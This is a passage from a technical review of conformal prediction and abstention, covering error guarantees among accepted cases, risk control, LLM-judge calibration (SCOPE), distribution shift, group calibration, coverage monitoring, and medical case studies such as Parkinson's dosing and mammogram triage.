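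However, their formula for the resulting limit on the accepted error uses 6.6% in the numerator, but the argument supports only a looser figure of 10%. If 40% of the sets at the stricter level hold one label and none are empty, the limit should be 25%, but the printed formula gives 16.5%.

The formula can also estimate the error rate among accepted cases before any new labels arrive. If 1,000 new cases produce 500 single-label sets and 20 empty ones at α = 0.1, the estimate is (100 − 20)/500 = 16%. The new cases must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the estimate becomes noisy when α is large, because many sets are then empty and few cases are accepted.

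A developer cannot reach every acceptance rate by adjusting α. As α rises, prediction sets with both labels lose one, but sets with one label become empty. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour method on the qsar-biodeg dataset, and no value of α produced single-label sets for more than about 40% of the cases, so the abstention rate could not fall below about 60%.

### A test on preterm births

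Adetunji and Oyewusi (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, tried to predict preterm birth from the electrical activity of the uterus, measured with electrodes on the abdomen. They used 300 recordings, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended before 37 weeks. They tested each recording on a model that had not been trained or calibrated with it, and calculated a separate conformal cutoff for each outcome.

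At α = 0.1, 72.7% of the prediction sets held both labels and 27.3% held one, so none were empty. If coverage were exactly 90%, the accepted error would be 0.1/0.273, or about 37%. The reported coverage of 89.7% gives 37.7%. The reported accuracy on single-label sets was 62.4%, an accepted error of 37.6%, which matches the formula to within rounding.

An accuracy of 62.4% is poor for this dataset, because 87.3% of the births were at term and a model that always predicted "term" would be right that often. The prevalence of preterm births (12.7%) is not a sensible baseline for accuracy, though the paper uses it as one in its results table, where it describes the accuracy as 4.9 times the prevalence.

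The model had learned nothing useful. A random preterm recording had a 49.3% chance of outscoring a random term one, about the same as a coin toss. Conformal prediction still reached almost exactly the intended coverage by returning both labels for most recordings. Adetunji and Oyewusi conclude that coverage, abstention and accuracy on single-label sets need to be read together.

Coverage may also be too low for preterm births, which the overall figure would not show. If the sets were unrelated to the outcome, as the ranking result suggests, the published figures imply that about 18% of recordings got the set "term" and 9% got "preterm". Coverage would then be about 91% for term births but only 82% for preterm births, although separate cutoffs should ensure 90% for both. Such a shortfall would not be surprising with only 38 preterm births to divide between training, calibration and testing.

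### Calibrating on cases that would also have been accepted

One remedy is to require coverage among the accepted cases alone, which statisticians call selection-conditional coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | the system accepts X) ≥ 1 − α.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, use an earlier analysis of drug data to show why ordinary coverage can be insufficient. At a nominal error level of 1%, more than 30% of the prediction sets that contained only the label "active" were wrong. Ordinary coverage allows this because it limits the error rate over all compounds. If 3% of compounds get such a set and the overall miss rate is 1%, up to a third of those sets can be wrong.

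The rank argument fails for accepted cases because they are no longer exchangeable with the whole calibration set. Jin and Ren restore exchangeability by leaving out some of the calibration cases:

1. Apply the acceptance rule to the new case, and continue only if the system accepts it.
2. Let each calibration case trade places with the new one, and check whether the system would have accepted it there.
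3. Compute q from only the calibration cases that pass this check.

If the rule is a fixed limit on the score, the calibration cases that pass the check are those within the limit. The exchange matters for rules that compare cases. For example, if the system accepts the ten highest-scoring messages of the day, a calibration message passes if it would have been in the top ten in place of the new message. The method works for any rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration cases, including rules that accept a case because its ordinary conformal interval is short or lies above a threshold.

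The recalibrated set can again contain both labels. Suppose a system accepts scores of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, and 300 of 1,000 calibration messages qualify. The classifier is wrong on 60 of those 300. At α = 0.1, the rank is ⌈301 × 0.9⌉ = 271, so q is one of the 60 large errors, say 0.95. An accepted message that scores 0.97 gets only "yes", but one that scores 0.93 gets both labels.

If the system then abstains on the messages with both labels, it has selected cases a second time, and the guarantee does not cover the remaining messages. Jin and Ren's method is therefore most useful when someone will act on the set or interval for every selected case, such as when chemists want reliable activity ranges for the compounds they have chosen to test.

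### Limiting the harm over all cases

Conformal risk control replaces the miss rate with another measure of loss, such as the severity of the harmful messages that a filter lets through. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, describes the standard version. Each case has a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold rises. The method chooses the lowest threshold for which

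(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the largest possible loss on the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is then at most α.

For abstention, the loss can be 1 if the model gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Raising the confidence threshold never adds wrong answers, so this loss meets the condition. With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.02, the method chooses the lowest threshold that leaves at most 19 wrong answers.

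This limits wrong answers to 2% of all cases. If the system answers only 10% of cases, up to a fifth of its answers can be wrong. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call this kind of measure the marginal deployment risk. They recommend it when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, for instance when a laboratory has a fixed budget for following up inactive compounds.

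Their own method, SCoRE, controls this risk with e-values. For each new case, it calculates a non-negative e-value whose product with the unknown loss averages at most 1. The system accepts a case only if its e-value is at least 1/α. The loss on an accepted case is then at most α times this product, so the expected loss from accepted cases is at most α. The loss can take any value between 0 and 1, and could measure, for example, the difference between a generated radiology report and an expert's.

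### Controlling the accepted error directly

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, try to limit the accepted error itself for a language model that judges which of two responses to a user is better. Such judges often favour the response in a particular position, so SCOPE runs the judge with the responses in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the judge gives a response a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, the average is 75%. The method converts this average into an entropy, which is highest at 50%, and accepts the judgment if the entropy is below a threshold.

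To set the threshold, SCOPE uses calibration comparisons with known human preferences. It chooses the highest threshold for which

(number of wrong accepted judgments) + 1 ≤ α × (number of accepted judgments).

At α = 0.1, the rule can accept 400 calibration judgments if at most 39 are wrong. The smallest set it can accept is ten judgments, all of them correct.

Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on three benchmarks with four open models released in 2024. For each benchmark, they sampled 2,000 comparisons and split them at random into equal calibration and test sets 1,000 times. The table gives the average results at α = 0.1 for the smallest and largest judges. In the column for answering everything, the judge sees the responses in one order only. Badshah and colleagues call the acceptance rate "coverage".

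| Judge | Benchmark | Error when answering everything | Accepted error with SCOPE | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 26.9% | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chatbot Arena | 24.9% | 9.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 24.3% | 9.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 24.5% | 9.8% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chatbot Arena | 19.8% | 9.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | RewardBench | 13.4% | 9.9% | 93.5% |

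The averages are all just below 10%, so the error rate among accepted comparisons probably exceeded 10% in many individual splits. Stricter limits can lead to abstention on most comparisons. At α = 0.05, the smaller judge accepted only 1.8% of the comparisons on MT-Bench.

The paper also reports that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgments as a simple threshold without the extra 1. But the simple method used the judge's ordinary confidence from a single order, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the calibration rule and the better uncertainty measure. The extra 1 makes acceptance slightly harder, which suggests that the gain came from the uncertainty measure.

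Exchangeability alone does not guarantee an accepted error of at most α, although Badshah and colleagues claim that it does. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of comparisons, and its uncertainty is unrelated to its errors. At α = 0.1, the ten least uncertain calibration judgments are all correct with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. When they are, SCOPE accepts some new judgments. Whenever it accepts any from this judge, the accepted error is 20%, twice the claimed limit.

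The proof wrongly treats the new comparison as interchangeable with the calibration comparisons after those have been used to choose the threshold. SCOPE picks a threshold at which the calibration judgments do well, and the new judgment has no influence on that choice. The proof relies on *LEC* (2025), which takes the same step.

No other calibration rule can fully solve this problem. Even a bad judge can produce a flawless calibration sample by luck, so any method that accepts cases after such a sample will sometimes accept cases from the judge in the example. This is extremely unlikely with a large calibration set, and SCOPE's results show that the method can work well when uncertainty is informative. But the low error among accepted cases then comes from the data and the judge, and exchangeability alone does not ensure it.

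### Weaker guarantees that hold

Angelopoulos studies almost the same rule as SCOPE, without the extra 1, and accounts for the missing term. The accepted error can increase as the threshold rises. If only the most confident of ten accepted answers is wrong, raising the threshold until just that answer remains increases the accepted error from 10% to 100%. Standard conformal risk control can therefore fail badly with this measure.

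He addresses this by measuring stability, which is how much the average loss changes if one case is left out when the method chooses the threshold. If this change is at most β, the expected loss exceeds its limit by at most β. The paper adds the same β to the limit on error among accepted cases. However, the loss is averaged over all cases, so the excess error among accepted cases can be as large as β divided by the acceptance rate.

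In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos used 1,000 calibration images and aimed for 90% accuracy on accepted images. The estimated β was 0.006, which would allow one extra percentage point of error if the system accepted 60% of the images. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction for β and slightly above it with one. The estimate of β comes from resampling the calibration data and has not yet been proven reliable.

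Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, bound the excess loss without an estimate of stability. For a method that chooses among m thresholds using n calibration cases, the bound is of the order of √(log(m)/n). With 100 thresholds, this is about 0.07 for 1,000 cases and 0.007 for 100,000, before multiplying by a constant. Like β, the bound applies to the average over all cases.

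Another option is to average the error rate among accepted cases over batches of new cases, counting a batch as zero if the system accepts nothing. Bai and Jin call this the selective deployment risk, and SCoRE controls it for any exchangeable data. This guarantee differs from the one that SCOPE claims. Suppose a method accepts judgments from the judge with a constant 20% error rate in 40% of the batches. The average over all batches is then 0.4 × 20% = 8%, within a limit of 10%, although one in five accepted judgments is wrong.

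Developers can also ask for a threshold whose accepted error is at most α with high probability, such as 95%, over the choice of calibration set. The simplest method is to fix the acceptance rule first and then count the errors on a separate set of independent cases. If the system accepts 400 of these and gets 28 wrong, the observed accepted error is 7%, and the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 9.5%, using the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for proportions. Even with no errors, developers need at least 29 accepted cases to show at this confidence level that the accepted error is below 10%.

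If the developers try several thresholds on the same cases and keep the best, they must correct for having chosen among them. With 20 thresholds, each bound would need a failure probability of 0.25% to keep the overall failure probability at 5%. The Learn-then-Test method, which treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test, was clearly more conservative than the average-based methods in Angelopoulos's ImageNet experiment.

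A low accepted error is of little use if the system rarely answers. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore combine an upper bound on the accepted error, or another loss, with lower bounds on the acceptance rate and the system's net benefit. The net benefit is the value of the accepted cases minus the cost of the abstentions, so it depends on costs, as Chow's rule does. All three bounds hold together with a chosen probability, even after the method searches a fixed list of thresholds. If no threshold meets the requirements, the method reports that the task is infeasible.

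The gain over simpler bounds depends on the data. Yu and Liu certified acceptance rates up to 22 percentage points higher than a standard bound allowed on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which the model labels every pixel, but the standard bound did better on ADE20K, another image collection. Their guarantee requires independent cases, while SCoRE requires only exchangeability.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

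A case that leads to abstention can be ambiguous or unfamiliar, which matches the earlier distinction between noisy outcomes and a lack of similar training cases. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues link prediction sets containing both labels to ambiguity and empty sets to unfamiliarity. This works for some nonconformity scores, such as the distance from the new case to the nearest known case with the label being tested. With that score, a message close to both harmful and harmless examples gets both labels, and a message far from every example gets an empty set.

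An empty set has a different meaning when the intervals are based on the absolute error of a classifier's score. If q = 0.3, a message that scores 0.5 gets an empty set, even if it is a familiar kind of message on which reviewers are evenly divided. An unfamiliar message may score 0.99 and get the single label "yes". To detect unfamiliar messages, the developers need a separate measure, such as the distance to the nearest training cases, which CREDO uses to widen its intervals.

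The choice of measure also affects whether abstaining more often makes the remaining answers more accurate. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that the accuracy of the accepted cases never falls as the confidence threshold rises if and only if the cases above any threshold are at least as accurate on average as those in any range just below it. Suppose 100 cases with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are 95% accurate, and 100 cases with a higher confidence are 85% accurate. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 then lowers the accuracy of the accepted cases from 90% to 85%. Developers can check for such reversals on held-out data before deploying a system.

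Doku tested this on film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. When the main problem was too little data about new users or films, accuracy rose almost steadily with the threshold. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training ratings, accuracy fell at three steps as the threshold rose, which was no better than random abstention. A user with hundreds of old ratings can still have changed their taste. With measures based on disagreement between several models or on how recent the data were, accuracy fell at only one or two steps.

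Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases also need different treatment after referral. For an ambiguous case, a reviewer may need more information, such as the rest of a conversation or another medical test. For an unfamiliar case, the reviewer's label is useful training data because it can help the model answer similar cases later.

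## When new cases differ from the calibration data

A single unfamiliar case can lead to a bad answer. If many new cases differ from the calibration cases, the coverage guarantee fails, because it requires the new and calibration cases to be exchangeable.

A new location or new equipment can break this assumption. A hospital may share its model with another that treats sicker patients or uses a different laboratory, and a replacement sensor may read slightly higher than the old one. The assumption can also fail over time, for instance when senders adopt new slang or moderators start to judge the same message more strictly.

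Repeated measurements cause a less obvious failure, as in the urinary infection study. Calibrating on many records from the same few people does not show how the model will perform on someone new.

People may also choose inputs to deceive the model. Suppose each rewording of a threat has a 5% chance of scoring so low that the interval misses the panel's rating. If these chances are independent, a sender who tries 20 rewordings has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. The model is no worse on ordinary messages, but the calibration set doesn't reflect this kind of search because nobody looked for the model's worst mistakes when collecting it.

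### How coverage can fall while the interval looks the same

The first worked example had 19 calibration errors and q = 0.31. If every error doubles after deployment, only errors that would have been at most 0.155 without the doubling stay within 0.31. Only 13 of the 19 calibration errors are that small, so coverage falls from 90% to roughly two thirds.

The drop depends on the distribution of the errors. This table assumes normally distributed errors and a large calibration set.

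| Size of errors after deployment | Coverage of f(x) ± q |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 90% |
| 1.25 times as large | 81% |
| 1.5 times as large | 73% |
| twice as large | 59% |
| three times as large | 42% |

The output does not show that the cases have changed. A message that scores 0.5 still gets the interval 0.19 to 0.81, although 90% coverage would now require ±0.62, which covers the whole scale for this message. If the scores are distributed as before, a system that abstains when the interval contains a threshold abstains just as often. But the share of wrong automatic decisions may now exceed the guaranteed limit of 10% of all messages.

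### Why intervals need not widen on unfamiliar cases

The interval f(x) ± q has the same width for every case, so it does not widen for an unfamiliar one. Other intervals vary in width, but their widths come from models trained on the old data.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets with a coverage target of 95%. It compared three situations. In the first, test cases came from the same source as the training and calibration cases. Under a soft shift, new cases were concentrated at one end of the range but overlapped the old ones. Under a hard shift, they lay outside the old range or came from new conditions, such as a type of engine fault missing from the training data. The table gives averages over the seven datasets for three conformal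 methods.

| Method | Coverage, same source | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width under hard shift, as a share of the outcome's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width, f(x) ± q | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Gaussian process, scaled errors | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

One dataset shows why the second method failed. Researchers trained models based on decision trees to predict the heating needs of buildings with windows covering up to 25% of a reference area, then tested them at 40%. Beyond the training range, a tree repeats the prediction for its outermost group of training cases. The average prediction at 40% was therefore 22.8 kWh per square metre, the same as at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. The intervals did not move up with the outcomes and contained only 4% of them.

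A Gaussian process is a model whose intervals widen as new cases get farther from the training data, but assumptions made before deployment determine how fast they widen. Its coverage under hard shift ranged from 32% on yacht data to 100% on concrete data.

Prediction sets can shrink as coverage falls. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain classification tasks. The models learned from data before February 2020, the calibration cases came from February to July 2020, and the test cases came from later in the pandemic. With a 90% target, coverage for payment terms fell from 90.8% to 13.7%, while coverage for sales offices stayed at 99.9%. On the tasks with the largest drops, the models assigned high scores to wrong classes and returned smaller sets. In two of these tasks, the model relied mainly on a document's identification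 number, and almost none of the later numbers had appeared in the training data.

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, applied five kidney disease classifiers from a hospital in India to 97 patients in Boston. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%, but prediction sets still held no more than one label on average. This was an extreme test because seven of the 24 inputs were unavailable in Boston and were filled in with typical values from India. The models also ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance, even though the diagnosis was calculated from creatinine, one of their inputs, so a data-processing problem may have contributed to the failure.

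A wide interval can still be a useful warning, but a narrow one does not show that a case is familiar.

### Uneven coverage when nothing has changed

Coverage can be poor for some cases even if exchangeability holds. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration messages are in English and 100 are in Spanish, and the interval f(x) ± q contains the rating for 840 of the English messages and 60 of the Spanish ones. Overall coverage is 90%, but coverage is 93% for English and 60% for Spanish.

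Coverage can also be too low within a rare and dangerous class. If a class makes up a share μ of all cases, overall coverage of 1 − α guarantees coverage of only 1 − α/μ within the class. At α = 0.1, this is 60% for a class that makes up a quarter of cases and zero for one that makes up a tenth or less.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of death among intensive care patients, using 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals, with different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. With a single cutoff and a model based on decision trees, overall coverage was 89.5%, almost exactly the target, but it was 97.1% for patients who survived and only 15.5% for those who died. About 94% of patients got the single label "survives", so a system that answers whenever the prediction set holds one label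 would rarely have abstained.

The scale of the scores strongly affects this gap. One variant covered 16% of deaths. Multiplying its predicted odds of death by four raised that coverage to 59%, and dividing them by four lowered it to 2%. The ranking of patients did not change, and overall coverage stayed between 89% and 90%.

### Separate calibration for groups and classes

The remedy is to calculate a separate q for each group. In the example, Spanish messages would get a wider interval based on the 100 Spanish calibration errors. This method and the separate cutoffs for each class described earlier are both examples of Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides cases into groups by their features, their labels or both. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage is then at least 1 − α within every group if the cases are exchangeable.

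Each group needs its own calibration cases, and rare groups require a large sample. If 1% of messages are threats, the developers need about 10,000 randomly sampled messages to get 100 threats. Calibrating separately for each combination of five languages and two verdicts would require enough cases in each of ten groups.

Better coverage of a rare class can also increase abstention. In the hospital study, separate cutoffs for the two outcomes raised coverage of deaths from 15.5% to 90.3%, while the share of patients given both labels rose from zero to 25%. The sets still covered none of the deaths among the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk. Calibrating separately for each combination of outcome and risk level raised coverage of these deaths to 92%, but 64% of all patients then got both labels.

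Calibrating each group separately does not correct for a change within a group, nor does it remove differences between hospitals that are hidden in the group's average coverage. In an example from You and colleagues, two groups of patients each have exactly 90% coverage overall. At one hospital, coverage is 80% for the first group and 100% for the second, and at the other hospital these figures are reversed.

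### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every individual case

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for each individual case:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee 1 − α coverage for each individual case under every distribution only if its intervals are too wide to be useful. If the outcome can be any number and no single case has positive probability, the interval for each case must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. For ratings between 0 and 1, the same argument gives an average length of at least 0.9 when α = 0.1.

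The proof adds one extremely rare case to the data:

1. Choose any message and any rating, such as 0.05.
2. Imagine a stream that is identical to the ordinary one, except that one message in a billion is exactly this message and always gets the rating 0.05.
3. The guarantee must hold for this stream too, so the interval for the message must contain 0.05 at least 90% of the time.
4. A sample of 1,000 calibration messages almost never includes the added message, so the method cannot tell the two streams apart. It must include 0.05 equally often on the ordinary stream.
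5. The same is true of every other rating, so each possible rating must be in the interval at least 90% of the time.

The result applies to easy prediction problems as well as hard ones.

Developers can still guarantee a minimum level of coverage in every group above a certain size without naming the groups in advance. If intervals miss 1% of cases overall, and all the misses fall in a group with a tenth of the cases, they miss 10% of that group. Intervals with 99% coverage therefore guarantee at least 90% coverage in every group of that size or larger, but they are wider for everyone than 90% intervals.

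### Weighting the calibration cases

If the mix of cases changes in a known way, developers can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weight w(x), or likelihood ratio, is how many times as common a case x is after deployment as in the calibration data.

Suppose half of all messages are in Spanish after deployment, instead of a tenth. With the old q, coverage falls to the average of 93% and 60%, or about 77%. The correct weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for English and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for Spanish. If W is the total weight of the calibration cases, each calibration error gets a share of

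w(xᵢ) / (W + w(x)).

The new case has the remaining share, w(x)/(W + w(x)), and the method treats its error as infinite. It sets q to the smallest calibration error at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. If the new case's share exceeds α, the calibration shares total less than 1 − α, so q and the interval are infinite and the system should abstain.

Weighting the calibration data restores the guarantee if the weights are correct, the data include every kind of case that can occur after deployment, and the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) explains the third condition. Statisticians call a change in the distribution of inputs alone covariate shift. If moderators start to rate the same messages more severely, weighting the old ratings cannot correct for it.

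Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the example, it is about 360 for 1,000 calibration messages, because the 100 Spanish messages have such large weights. The effective sample size is only a rough guide to how much coverage varies. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three shifts with the same effective sample size. The variance of coverage was as predicted in one, 12% higher than predicted in another, and 27% lower in the third.

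When the weights are unknown, developers can train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs and calculate the weights from its predicted odds. This requires new inputs but not their outcomes. Lawal and colleagues tested this with conformalized quantile regression. On six datasets with a soft shift, weighting raised average coverage from 91% to 95%, and coverage in the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%. These figures count only the answered cases, and the method abstained on 26%. With the exact weights it abstained on 28%, so the abstentions came mainly from small effective samples, not from errors in estimating the weights.

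Under hard shift, the weighted method abstained on 85% of cases, which was usually right because the calibration data contained almost no relevant cases. However, on the concrete dataset it answered 3% of cases, and its intervals covered only 67% of those.

Text is difficult to weight because almost every message is new. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) convert prompts into numerical representations of their meaning and estimate weights from these. They replace the new prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight to avoid sets that contain every possible answer. But this gives every prompt the same cutoff, so a very unfamiliar prompt no longer causes the method to abstain. They report more reliable coverage than standard conformal prediction on a multiple-choice benchmark. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional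 Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a method that avoids estimating the likelihood ratio.

### Updating the error level as outcomes arrive

If outcomes become known soon after each prediction, the system can correct itself without knowing how the data have changed. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the error level after each case:

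new level = old level + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens later intervals, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one interval in ten misses. If the level falls to zero or below, the interval covers the whole scale.

The long-run guarantee needs no exchangeability, and it holds even if someone chooses the inputs to deceive the model. At or below zero, the intervals never miss, so the level rises again. At or above 1, the sets are empty and always miss, so it falls. Because the level cannot drift far outside this range, the increases and decreases must nearly cancel. After T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

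(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT)

if the level starts at α. In the example, this is about 9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000.

This guarantee holds only on average over time. A method could meet it by covering the whole scale for most messages and returning empty sets for the others. In Lee's study, adaptive conformal inference raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three worst tasks. But on a task with 459 classes, the resulting sets contained 74% to 89% of the classes, which made the sets almost useless.

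If moderators review only the messages on which the system abstains, their verdicts won't reveal misses among the messages it decides itself. The system therefore needs verdicts on those messages too.

### Calibrating on whole patients or sites

When cases come in clusters, the developers should keep each cluster entirely in either the training set or the calibration set. Lawal and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft engines, predicting how long each would last before failure. When the calibration set consisted of whole engines, f(x) ± q covered 96% of outcomes on new engines, against a target of 95%. When they split each engine's records between training and calibration, coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst range of remaining life. The model had already seen other records from the calibration engines, so its errors on them were smaller than its errors on new engines.

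The developers can get an exact guarantee for new people by picking one record at random from each person in the calibration data. If the new person is exchangeable with the others, these records are exchangeable with a randomly chosen record from the new person. The same method works for hospitals, but a 90% interval requires at least nine hospitals in the calibration data. The guarantee holds on average over possible new hospitals, so coverage at a particular hospital can still be low.

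### Monitoring observed coverage

The most direct check is to collect outcomes after deployment and count how many fall outside their intervals. Suppose the developers check 20 random messages at a time and raise an alarm if at least six intervals miss. If true coverage is still 90%, about 1% of batches raise a false alarm. If errors have doubled in size and coverage has dropped to 59%, about 89% of batches raise an alarm. Detecting a smaller drop, from 90% to 85%, with similar reliability takes about 500 messages.

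The sample must include cases the system decided itself, since no reviewer would catch errors in them. The developers should also count misses separately for each class and site. In the hospital study, overall coverage would have looked normal even though the prediction sets missed most deaths.

Checking only the inputs is faster because it requires no outcomes, but it cannot show how serious a shift is. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight of Lee's supply-chain tasks, including the one where coverage barely changed. The test results had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage.

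Coverage can drop suddenly even if it was good in the past. Lawal and colleagues calibrated an air-quality sensor on data from before December and then followed it through the winter. Conformalized quantile regression covered at least 93% of outcomes in every month before December, but between 86% and 93% in each month from December to March.

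## Results in medicine, driving and AI evaluation

Researchers have put conformal or Venn-Abers intervals around model outputs in many fields. The intervals have different targets, and few of the systems abstain. The table compares five recent uses, including one that may not be conformal.

| Use | Target | What the interval guarantees | What makes the system abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses for Parkinson's disease | Change in the daily dose | 80% coverage, averaged over patients | Nothing yet |
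| Mammograms | Cancer or no cancer | No stated guarantee | A case in the "uncertain" zone |
| Pulse sensors | Blood pressure, or an irregular heartbeat | Average coverage if new patients resemble the calibration data | No tested rule |
| Lane changes | Chance that a car changes lanes | Nothing, because video frames depend on each other | Nothing |
| Automated ratings of texts and images | A human rating | Usually 90% coverage, averaged over items | In one proposal, a set that contains every rating |

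### Drug doses for Parkinson's disease

Doctors who treat Parkinson's disease often adjust drug doses by trial and error. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system to help them. A classifier predicts whether a patient's medication needs to change, and a second model predicts the relative change in the total daily dose. The second model's target is the change recorded in hospital data, so a prediction interval can contain the target even if another dose would have been better for the patient.

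The method uses the width of the classifier's Venn-Abers interval to adjust the dose interval. Let u(x) be this width for a patient and ū its average over the calibration set. The difficulty estimate is

σ(x) = 1 + β(u(x)/ū − 1),

where β controls how strongly the dose interval responds. The dose interval is then f(x) ± q·σ(x), as in the scaled method described earlier. With β = 0.7, a patient whose Venn-Abers interval is twice the average width has σ = 1.7, and one whose interval is half the average width has σ = 0.65.

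Diaz-Rincon and colleagues tested the method on past data from 631 hospital patients, with a coverage target of 80%. They compared it with fixed-width intervals, f(x) ± q.

| Patients, by Venn-Abers width | Coverage, fixed width | Coverage, CASCADE | Length, fixed width | Length, CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest third | 81.1% | 69.7% | 0.113 | 0.069 |
| Middle third | 86.5% | 82.0% | 0.113 | 0.100 |
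| Widest third | 85.4% | 91.7% | 0.113 | 0.292 |
| All | 84.0% | 80.1% | 0.113 | 0.148 |

The paper's main result is that intervals for the first group were 38.9% shorter. But they missed the recorded change in 30% of cases, above the intended 20%. The percentages imply that this group had 122 test cases. If these were independent, a miss rate this high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Extra misses are especially concerning in this group because doctors are most likely to act on a narrow interval.

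The results for fixed-width intervals suggest that this happened because the Venn-Abers width did not identify the patients whose doses were hardest to predict. If a wide Venn-Abers interval were a sign of a large dose error, fixed-width intervals would have the lowest coverage in the last group, but their coverage there was slightly higher than in the first group. CASCADE also did worse on the interval score, with 0.392 against 0.282 for fixed-width intervals (lower is better). Diaz-Rincon and colleagues accept this in exchange for wider intervals for uncertain patients.

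The Venn-Abers width is also misinterpreted in CASCADE's motivating example, which contrasts a patient with a 99% chance of needing a change with one at 55% and assumes that the second has a wide interval. The width depends mainly on how many calibration cases support the estimate. A patient at 55% can have a very narrow Venn-Abers interval if many similar cases exist, and CASCADE would then shorten the dose interval.

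The main test included only patients whose medication changed, which a hospital would not know in advance. An additional test selected patients by the classifier's prediction instead. The average length of the fixed-width intervals rose from 0.113 to 0.662, and CASCADE's intervals averaged 0.684 with 80% coverage. The widest third of CASCADE's intervals were only 1.4 times as long as the narrowest third, compared with 4.2 times in the main test. This additional test is closer to actual use, and its intervals are probably too long to guide a dose.

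CASCADE always gives an interval. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues want doctors to treat a wide interval as a warning, and they plan to add a formal abstention rule.

### Three zones for mammograms

Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a system presented at a radiology conference in late 2026 that sorts mammograms into three zones. In the "rule-in" zone, a positive AI prediction is considered reliable, and in the "rule-out" zone, a negative one is. In the "uncertain" zone, radiologists should rely on their own assessment.

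These zones resemble the single-label rule, with the uncertain zone in place of a set that holds both labels. But Hall does not mention conformal prediction or explain how the researchers set the zones, and two thresholds on an ordinary score could produce the same three zones. The results are therefore not evidence for or against conformal prediction.

The system's mean sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) was 95% in the article's text and 93% in its summary, compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Its negative predictive value (the share of negative readings that were correct) was 94.6%, compared with 71.1% for standard AI and 66.4% without AI. Specificity and positive predictive value did not differ significantly.

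The sensitivity and negative predictive value together imply that roughly half of the test cases were cancers, so these figures do not describe ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. Without AI, a third of the negative readings were wrong, which would be impossible at that rate. Hall does not say how the researchers counted uncertain cases. If they excluded these cases from the system's sensitivity, they compared its results on easier cases with the other methods' results on all cases. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says that larger reader studies and tests on diverse screening populations are still needed.

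### Pulse sensors and unseen patients

Smartwatches and hospital pulse oximeters shine light into the skin and measure how much of it returns or passes through. Models can use this signal to estimate blood pressure or detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. In *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) advise device makers and doctors on how to report the uncertainty of these estimates.

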